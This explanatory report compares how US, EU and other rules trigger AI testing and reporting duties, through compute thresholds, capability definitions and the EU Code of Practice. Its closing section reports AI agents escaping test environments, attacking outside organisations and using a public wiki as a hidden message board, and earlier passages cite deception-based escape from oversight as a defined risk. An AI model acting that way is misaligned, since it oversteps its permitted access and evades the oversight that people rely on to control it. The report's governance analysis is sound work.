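# Whether AI testing and reporting duties should attach to developers or to model capabilities

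## Who must test and report, and what sets off the duty

Testing and reporting duties for advanced AI are legal requirements on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company under such a duty must test its models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and report the results to the public or a government agency. A US executive order introduced such reporting duties in October 2023, and the European Union and several US states have since written their own.

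Most of these rules cover foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Lawmakers are concerned about large-scale harms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Few AI systems are close to posing such a risk. Toner and Fist noted in their 2023 summary of a series of expert workshops that large, cutting-edge systems make up only a small fraction of the AI in use, so lawmakers have to specify which ones they mean.

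### Trigger and duty

The trigger of a testing or reporting rule is the condition that determines whether a company or model is covered. The duty is what the covered party must then do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes the two as the "trigger" and the "substance" of a law. Everyday talk of "regulating models" or "regulating companies" does not separate them.

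A statute could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and require that developer to watch for saboteurs among its staff. The trigger would be a fact about one model, but the duty would cover the whole company, including work unrelated to that model. Conversely, a law could apply to companies that spend more than a certain sum on AI, and require them to publish a description of how each model they offer to the public should behave. Laws in force in US states already combine different kinds of triggers.

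Legislators can change the trigger without changing the duty, and vice versa. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one amendment to the SB 53 bill excluded foundation models below the computing threshold, which narrowed the trigger, and another simplified the required disclosures, which lightened the duty. The distinction also helps sort objections, since someone who thinks audits are a waste of money is objecting to the duty, while the complaint that a ten-person start-up should not have to undergo one is about the trigger.

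### Four kinds of trigger

Many triggers are thresholds. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the Joint California Policy Working Group, an expert body that advised the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US banking law, for example, requires closer supervision of banks with $250 billion or more in assets. For AI, the quantity can describe the company, the resources used to develop a model, the model's abilities, or its use.

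A developer-based trigger depends on a company's revenue, staff or yearly spending on AI. The working group advised against the usual measures of business size. A threshold based on staff or total revenue could miss a leading AI developer that has few employees for its importance, but would catch a large firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. A trigger based on AI spending alone avoids part of this problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer it in their case for regulating companies.

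A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It stands in for capability because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable.

A capability-based trigger depends on what the model can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes two ways of writing one. Lawmakers can name a test and a passing mark, much as US product law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million and leaves the testing to laboratories. Or they can describe the dangerous ability in general terms and let an agency or a court decide which models have it. A capability trigger is harder to word than a lead limit because there is no agreed way to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

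A use-based trigger depends on what happens after a model is released. It may be based on the number of users, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or on purposes such as hiring and insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues for considering context because strict computing limits could hold back large, low-risk models in climate research or public health. For catastrophic risks, however, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some of the worst properties, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, where the eventual user can neither detect nor correct them. Lawmakers would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of a technology while new uses are still appearing.

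The triggers also differ in when they can be applied and who can check the result. The working group gave some weight to both differences.

| Trigger | When the answer is available | Who outside the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | From the yearly accounts, before a new model exists | Auditors of those accounts |
| Training compute | As an estimate, before training starts | Operators of the data centres |
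| Measured capability | After training | Testers with access to the model |
| Use | After release | Market monitors; even the developer may not know, if people can download the model |

Timing limits what a duty can achieve. A developer who learns only after release that a rule applies cannot go back and handle the training data differently.

### What training compute measures

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, through multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOPS measures the speed of hardware, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. A slow cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many FLOP as a fast one running for a month, and a threshold in FLOP treats the two resulting models the same way.

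The US order of 2023 set its thresholds at 10^26 training operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, which is a hundred times the US threshold for biological models and a tenth of the one for general models. In US state law, a foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

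The gaps between these thresholds are easier to picture in terms of electricity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that a frontier training run in 2026 takes about 3×10^26 operations and 83 gigawatt-hours, roughly what Estonia uses in four days. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 28 gigawatt-hours, a run of 10^25 about 2.8, and a run of 10^23 less than 0.03. AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, took about 10^17 operations. Based on models from 2012 to 2026, the paper estimates that training compute grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year, a rate at which the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in under two years. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models when a bill passes may therefore cover ordinary ones by the time an agency has hired staff to enforce it.

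The wording of each law determines which computing counts toward the threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases that remain awkward, such as a run that fails halfway and has to restart, or the computing used to generate artificial training data with another model. The thresholds exclude inference, which is the computing a company uses to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference, although a model often performs better when it has more computing power to work through a question.

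Compute is a practical measure because it is a single number that a developer can estimate early. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so an error can enter at either step.

### The main duties

In red-teaming, testers or programs they have written try to make a model produce harmful output, for example by rephrasing a refused request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current practice for stopping once the harmful text appears, without finding out whether a person could have acted on it or could have done as well with an ordinary web search.

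A capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a specified dangerous task, or measures how much the model helps a person do so compared with the tools that person already has. It can give a different answer from red-teaming about the same model. A model that refuses every request for help with a pathogen may look safe under red-teaming and still contain the relevant knowledge, which matters if somebody steals the model or removes its safeguards.

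A safety framework is a developer's written account of the risks it tests for, the limits it has set and what it will do when a model reaches one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, describes the typical commitment as conditional: if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds stronger security, release controls and monitoring. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level that calls for safeguards and a "Critical" level at which the company must halt further development until its protections meet a set standard. Several developers applied extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had reached such a limit. A law may require a company to publish its framework, and may also require the company to follow it. In both cases, the duty involves capability testing, even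 where revenue or compute triggers it.

Under an incident-reporting duty, a developer must notify the authorities when something goes wrong. Aviation and vaccine safety have long had such systems. They place little burden on a company until there is an event to report, and they can reveal dangers that no regulator had thought to list. But they depend on people reporting, and the California working group cites evidence of low compliance even when reports of adverse reactions to vaccines are mandatory.

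*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an outside audit as one in which a third party with secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including models used only internally, because tests of a single model cannot reveal weak security or poor decision-making. The supply of auditors is a constraint. The paper estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on that work.

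### Judging a trigger

A trigger is over-inclusive when it covers companies or models that do not pose the risk in question, and under-inclusive when it leaves out some that do. US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s became over-inclusive within a few years. They defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform in a second, but commercial machines soon passed that mark, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly until the measure became obsolete. Evasion and technical progress can also make a trigger under-inclusive. Toner and Fist compare a compute threshold with the US rule requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to break large payments into smaller ones. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability using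 little computing power. A compute threshold could therefore miss a dangerous distilled model while covering a harmless climate model.

Three standards make it possible to compare triggers: enforceability, coverage and burden.

A rule is enforceable if someone other than the company can establish, early enough to matter, that it applies. The working group points to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few then complied. Compute thresholds have a similar problem. In the three jurisdictions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines, regulators rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

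Coverage concerns how closely the parties under the rule match the parties that pose the risk, and whether that match will last. In its comments on a draft of the California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) similarly proposed that a definition should track risk and resist circumvention, and that it should also be clear and flexible. Those aims can conflict. Brundage and colleagues observe that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer than direct measures of capability, and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why lawmakers so often choose compute, revenue or spending.

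Burden is the money, time and effort it takes to comply with a rule or administer it. A start-up that cannot afford even a basic audit may decide not to launch a product, and an agency with few technical staff loses time on every harmless model it reviews. The burden also depends on what the rule requires once it applies. A broad trigger may be tolerable if it requires only a one-page notice to a regulator, but if it requires months of outside testing, each model included by mistake becomes expensive.

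## The 2023 US executive order: a capability definition with a computing threshold

Three months before the executive order, the White House obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from seven companies. The fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023). A company that did not sign had no duties under the commitments, however capable its models were.

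In the July commitments, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised red-teaming by their own staff and outside experts. The testing would cover, among other risks, help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking ability and whether a model could copy itself. The companies also promised to publish reports on their major releases. The promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. This was a loose capability-based trigger, since the document gave no method for deciding whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) pointed out that the commitments also did not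 say who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The definition in section 3(k)

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. The order covers many subjects, including civil rights and immigration, but only a few paragraphs set reporting duties for advanced models. Those duties apply to what section 3(k) calls a "dual-use foundation model".

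Most of the definition is technical. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data that people have not labelled), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. The remaining condition was about ability. The model had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. Section 3(k) gave three examples:

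- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not exempt it from the definition. Section 3(k) expressly included models released to users with safeguards against their unsafe capabilities. It also included models that could easily be modified to show such capabilities, for example with a little further training. Both provisions matter if somebody steals the model.

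*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the definition as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. The definition's weakness was its wording. Two competent teams could test the same model on the same pathogen and disagree about whether it lowered the barrier "substantially", and the order named no test to settle the disagreement.

### What companies had to report

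Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. For as long as the work continued, a company had to report its current and planned training, including how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its numerical parameters), how it secured them, the model's red-team test results, and what it had done in response to those results.

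The red-team results were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. But NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, and Commerce's deadline to begin collecting reports came six months earlier. Until the guidance was ready, companies were to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

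The section did not expressly require companies to run tests, so during the interim period a company that tested less would have had less to report. In the *Time* article *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) wrote that the order required companies only to inform the government of their results, without specifying what would follow from a bad one. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall that the consequences of a failed test were "totally unclear".

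The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of linked machines capable of training such models) to report its location and computing power, even if they were not building a model. These reports could have given the government a partial check on developers' own figures, at least where a developer rented its machines from another company.

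### Where 10^26 came from

Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to define, and regularly update, the "technical conditions" that would bring models and clusters under the reporting duty. Until it did so, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. For clusters, the interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on machines in a single data centre linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

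The drafters needed a numerical threshold partly because they wanted reports about planned training, before there was a model to test. The capability definition was hard to apply even to finished models. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call the order the first living example of a compute threshold, but they trace support for one to earlier in 2023. That May, two of the companies most likely to owe reports under the order suggested this kind of trigger. OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best option then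 available for deciding which models to regulate.

Scharre, who attended a White House briefing, told Henshall that according to an official, the administration had set the threshold to exclude current models and probably cover the next generation. A senior official quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive also expected it to cover no system then on the market. The research organisation Epoch estimated that training GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, had taken 2×10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch also estimated that training compute was doubling every six months, a rate at which it would increase fivefold in about fourteen months.

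*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives another reason to set the threshold above every existing model: developers who cross it do not yet know what such models can do. On this view, the threshold identifies unfamiliar models as well as capable ones. This reason weakens once many developers have passed 10^26 and learned what such models can do, even if the models remain dangerous.

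Critics raised two objections to the threshold. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned, in Henshall's article, that companies might aim for similar performance with slightly less compute, particularly if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, quoted in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of 10^26 operations. His objection is stronger against a ban or a licence than against this order, which would have required the developer of such a model to give the government information but not to stop work. The paperwork was still a burden, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told developers to expect to "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies" once they crossed the threshold (Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*).

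### If the number and the definition disagreed

If a company had trained a model with 2×10^26 operations that was useless to an attacker, the model would have fallen outside the definition in section 3(k), but section 4.2(b) required reports for "any model" above the threshold. The company might have argued that the duty in section 4.2(a) applied only to dual-use foundation models, though the word "potential" in that section would have weakened the argument. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats the threshold as the only test for general-purpose models during the interim period, which is the more natural reading of the text.

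The more troubling case is a dangerous model below the threshold. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have fully met the definition in section 3(k), yet its developer would not have had to report it. The order contained no procedure for designating an individual model below the threshold, so Commerce would have had to change the technical conditions for everyone. It had wide discretion to do so, since the order did not limit those conditions to compute, but a change would have come only after someone outside the reporting system had noticed the problem.

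The biological threshold conflicted with the definition in another way. A model trained almost entirely on DNA could exceed the threshold without being a dual-use foundation model, because it is hard to describe such a model as trained on broad data or applicable across a wide range of contexts.

In practice, the capability definition stated the rule's purpose, and the computing threshold determined who had to report. Pistillo and colleagues defend this arrangement on the condition that the threshold serves as a first filter, leads to closer scrutiny and comes with a way to update it. On paper, the order included a way to update the threshold, but closer scrutiny depended on what the government could lawfully do with a report.

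Section 4.2(c) of the order used the amount of computing to determine capability. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce decided otherwise, a model counted as having that potential if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. This section relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

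### The Defense Production Act

A president cannot impose a reporting duty on private companies by order alone, and Congress had passed no law on advanced AI. The administration therefore used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose the duties on developers and cluster owners. The act lets the president take steps to keep US industry ready to supply the national defence. One provision allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports and to inspect company records. It expressly covers gathering information for studies of industry's capacity to support defence.

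The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also handles export controls, used a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to explain how AI safety fitted this power. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies were developing these models, and whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment and hard enough to sabotage. The bureau turned last to the danger at the centre of section 3(k), that adversaries or terrorists would use a model to develop weapons, and addressed it only indirectly, as something the defence industry had to prepare for.

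The choice of statute also determined who would see the results. The act makes information collected this way confidential unless the president finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Outside researchers, customers and rival developers would ordinarily have learned nothing from the reports, whereas the companies had promised in July 2023 to report publicly.

Charles Blanchard, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter and a former general counsel of the US Army and Air Force, told Henshall that using the act to compel disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to legal challenge. He did not expect a challenge soon, because nearly all the companies concerned were already working with the government voluntarily. Using the act to stop an unsafe model would, he thought, be "a stretch". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation disagreed, saying the act's powers were broad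 enough for the government to block a release or even order a model's deletion. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told CNBC that the department would judge whether companies' precautions were sufficient and hold the companies accountable, which went further than anything in section 4.2(a).

Blanchard's caution looks better founded, at least on enforcement, since the provision Commerce relied on concerns collecting information. The government's position became harder to defend in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that courts need no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts that agencies will keep the power to define technical terms where Congress has explicitly told them to. Here the explicit instruction came from a president rather than Congress, so a court would have had to decide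 for itself whether an act about industrial readiness extended to red-team results.

### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

Commerce collected its first reports without first issuing a regulation. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The rule proposed on September 11, 2024 would have replaced the one-time survey with an ongoing reporting duty, and companies would have had to determine for themselves whether it covered them.

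The rule applied to "covered US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the country. It also covered universities and research centres, but not foreign developers with no US entity, even if Americans used their models.

A covered person had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any acquisition of a cluster above the 10^20 threshold, that was under way or planned within six months. The rule repeated the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the duty to notify did not depend on it. The bureau counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one. For clusters, it raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines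 be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

Notifications were due in the middle of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. The questions would cover the order's three subjects and one that the bureau added, which was any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. A company that stopped all covered activity still had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

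The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the new survey would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one person's full-time work. If only five companies had to respond, each would need 1,000 hours. The estimate excludes the cost of running the red-team tests. Even so, the survey is a very small burden for companies that could afford 10^26 operations, and the estimate supports the argument that a high compute threshold spares small developers. The bureau expected more companies to reach the threshold as AI advanced, although later updates might limit the number.

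That light burden came with narrow coverage. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the threshold in September 2024 still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Nearly a year after the order, the duty would have applied to companies mainly because of their plans and their hardware. The bureau presented the reports as vital for ensuring that AI met stringent standards of safety and reliability, but the rule contained no such standards. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

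### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) directed White House advisers to immediately review every action taken under the old order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

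The reporting rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recorded it as unfinished in November 2024, and Pistillo and colleagues described its fate after the revocation as uncertain. Commerce no longer had the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out, and the quarterly reports never began. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. By then, the 10^26 threshold had also entered state politics, since a California senator had put it into a bill in February 2024. The White House addressed advanced AI again in an executive order that the law firm Paul Weiss dates to June 2, 2026.

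## The European Union, South Korea and China, 2023 to 2026

EU negotiators agreed on the outline of the AI Act in December 2023, weeks after the US order. The Act also combines a capability definition with a computing threshold, but it lets a developer contest the classification and lets the regulator add models below the threshold. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, makes computing power one of several conditions. China's rules, which date from 2023, attach to services offered to the public and use no computing threshold.

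### High-impact capabilities and the presumption above 10^25

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for "general-purpose AI models", roughly meaning foundation models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines on who these duties apply to. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The upper tier adds testing and incident-reporting duties for models "with systemic risk".

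Under the Act, systemic risk is a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The US order named dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, whereas the EU definition compares a model with its rivals. Read literally, the EU definition can stop applying to a model as its rivals improve, even though the model is no less dangerous.

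Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

As written, the first route does not depend on computing power. A model trained with 5×10^24 operations that equalled the best in the world would meet the condition, and its provider would have to notify the European Commission. But the Act specifies no benchmark or passing mark, so the provider could easily conclude that it had no duty to notify. The Commission itself calls this route the "compute threshold condition" in its explanation of the guidelines.

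The threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it, while the definition moves with the technology. When the negotiators chose 10^25, it was already below Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so the threshold covered the leading models from the start. A frontier training run in 2026 takes about thirty times the threshold, so the presumption now covers models well behind the frontier. Forecasters expect many more models to cross the threshold.

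Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission had not changed the number by July 27, 2026, the date of the official consolidated text. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended other parts of the Act that month, did not change it either. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six studies relevant to how the Act regulates these models. This research could support a change to the threshold.

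### One model, from notification to rebuttal

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will do so. A company that has budgeted 2×10^25 operations to train a language model for the EU market knows from its budget that the model will meet the condition, so it would be late if it waited for the operation count to pass 10^25.

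The notification has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The company may add arguments that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, it can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. A company using a fifteenth of the computing power of a frontier run could plausibly make the first argument. But under the article, these arguments are supposed to come with the notification, when training may not have begun. The company would then have to rely on forecasts, or on tests of smaller models, to show what the finished model will be unable to do.

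The European Commission says that if it accepts the arguments, the upper-tier duties end when the company receives the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a cautious company would have to start paying for tests while it waited, and could learn months later that they had not been required.

Allowing providers to rebut the presumption, which the US order did not do, makes a low threshold easier to defend. The provider of a harmless model can avoid the duties, though it must prove its case and the Commission has to examine each one. If dozens of ordinary models cross 10^25, a procedure meant for exceptions could become routine, and raising the threshold would then be less work for both providers and the Commission.

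### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some less advanced models may still pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

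The first four criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computing and the kinds of input and output. The others concern what the model can do and how many people it reaches, including benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of registered users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

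The Commission therefore considers capability, resources and use together when it designates a model, with no fixed weighting. This covers the case that the US order missed, a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to reach the threshold. Designation is hard for a developer to predict, because it can calculate its training operations in advance but doesn't know how the Commission will weigh autonomy against user numbers. Somebody also has to notice the model first, since a provider that believes it is outside the upper tier sends no notification. A provider whose model is designated may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

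Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model or accepted any rebuttal.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists this as a third of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

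The same modification can therefore have different legal results. The table takes a company that uses 5×10^24 operations to modify four different models.

| Training compute of the original model | One third | Does the company become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^24 | 1×10^24 | Yes |
| 1.2×10^25 | 4×10^24 | Yes |
| 6×10^25 | 2×10^25 | No |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | about 3.3×10^24 | Yes |

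The more computing power the original developer used, the more further training a modifier can do without taking on any duties. For a frontier model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the limit is 10^26, which is ten times the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines set this limit mainly to spare the many firms that make small adjustments, and it works well for them. A firm that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the firm takes on all the upper-tier duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

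The one-third threshold is weak because computing power is a poor measure of how a modification affects a model's safety. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so a company could remove the safeguards from a powerful open model and stay far below the threshold. The original provider would still have its duties, including assessing foreseeable misuse, but the company that created the more dangerous version would have no provider duties.

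Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reads the guidelines as keeping the original developer's smaller or more efficient variants within the general-purpose category if the larger models they came from met the test. That would close one possible gap in the lower tier.

### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

Article 55 sets the upper-tier duties. A provider must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Providers of open-source models are exempt from some lower-tier duties but must still meet all the upper-tier ones.

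Article 55 does not say which tests are good enough or who should run them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the article's duties and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

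The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Testers must seriously try to draw out a model's full ability, because a poor result may only mean that they prompted it badly or denied it useful tools. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set points during development and a full assessment before release, and they send the AI Office a report on the model. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. Few people specialise in this work, so the second exception could matter a lot. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need and published its findings in the European Commission's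 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The code sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health.

Some of the code's duties concern the company as a whole. Commitment 8, discussed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a provider to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The EU thus uses a fact about one model to trigger duties that extend to how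 its developer is managed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have owed these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the enforcement powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose these fines for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model, which gives it some means of checking what providers tell it.

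On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office. The unit that evaluates models had about as many staff as there were recipients. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number of staff at 36.

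The harder cases were incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it received it. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company publicly confirmed it, as Cornelißen notes.

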